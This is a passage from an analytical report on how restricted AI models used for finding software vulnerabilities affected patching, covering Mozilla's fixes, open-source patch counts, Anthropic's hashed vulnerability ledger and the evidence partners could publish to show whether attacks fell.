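When 1Password asked for feedback on its results, Anthropic agreed that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them, and recommended testing patches by running the program, with experts as the final reviewers. The P2Patch results suggest that these tests should include new attacks on the patched program. A restricted model may be well suited to this, since Mythos Preview's main advantage over public models was building exploits. A maintainer could have the model try to break a fix before publishing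 it, which would also show how easily an attacker could break it.

### More fixes, but no measurable fall in attacks

The programmes led to more fixes. Mozilla's results are the strongest evidence, because the company used a restricted model on its own product and counted the vulnerabilities it fixed rather than candidates. Anthropic's and OpenAI's open-source programmes add about 1,100 patches and accepted changes, although some of OpenAI's are not security fixes and the two totals may overlap.

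Nobody has shown that these fixes reduced attacks. Without a comparison group, Google's monthly counts of exploited flaws aren't enough to tell whether they did. The withdrawals from Pwn2Own are the closest thing to an observed benefit, but they concern one flaw, found with a model that OpenAI also released to the public.

The partners could supply some of the missing evidence. At the launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the vulnerabilities fixed, as far as it could disclose them, but the totals it gave in May and October were mostly for flaws that partners had found or verified. For each product, partners could publish how many of those flaws they fixed, when each fix became public and how many devices had it after a week, a month and three months. Companies whose products check for updates online probably have much of this information already.

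Even a few of these figures would help to distinguish the cases. Early access would have protected many people without creating a patch gap if most of the 129,000 flaws were in services that the partners run themselves. But if many were in firewalls, phones or hospital equipment, users could be exposed for months after each fix.

Anthropic could say which model found each of the flaws in Ghost and Rejetto, and when. Even if the attacks came after the patches, attackers might have found the flaws anyway.

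Anthropic's ledger could eventually help measure how often that happens. For each of its 7,349 entries, Anthropic has published a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding that doesn't reveal its details. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash. Researchers could then look for other people who reported the same flaw after its hash was published but before its details were.

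The dates require careful interpretation because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and takes some dates from its own records. Reports from other defenders would also provide little evidence about attackers. The most useful cases would be attacks on flaws that were already in the ledger but had no patch, because those attackers could not have learned of the flaws from a published fix.
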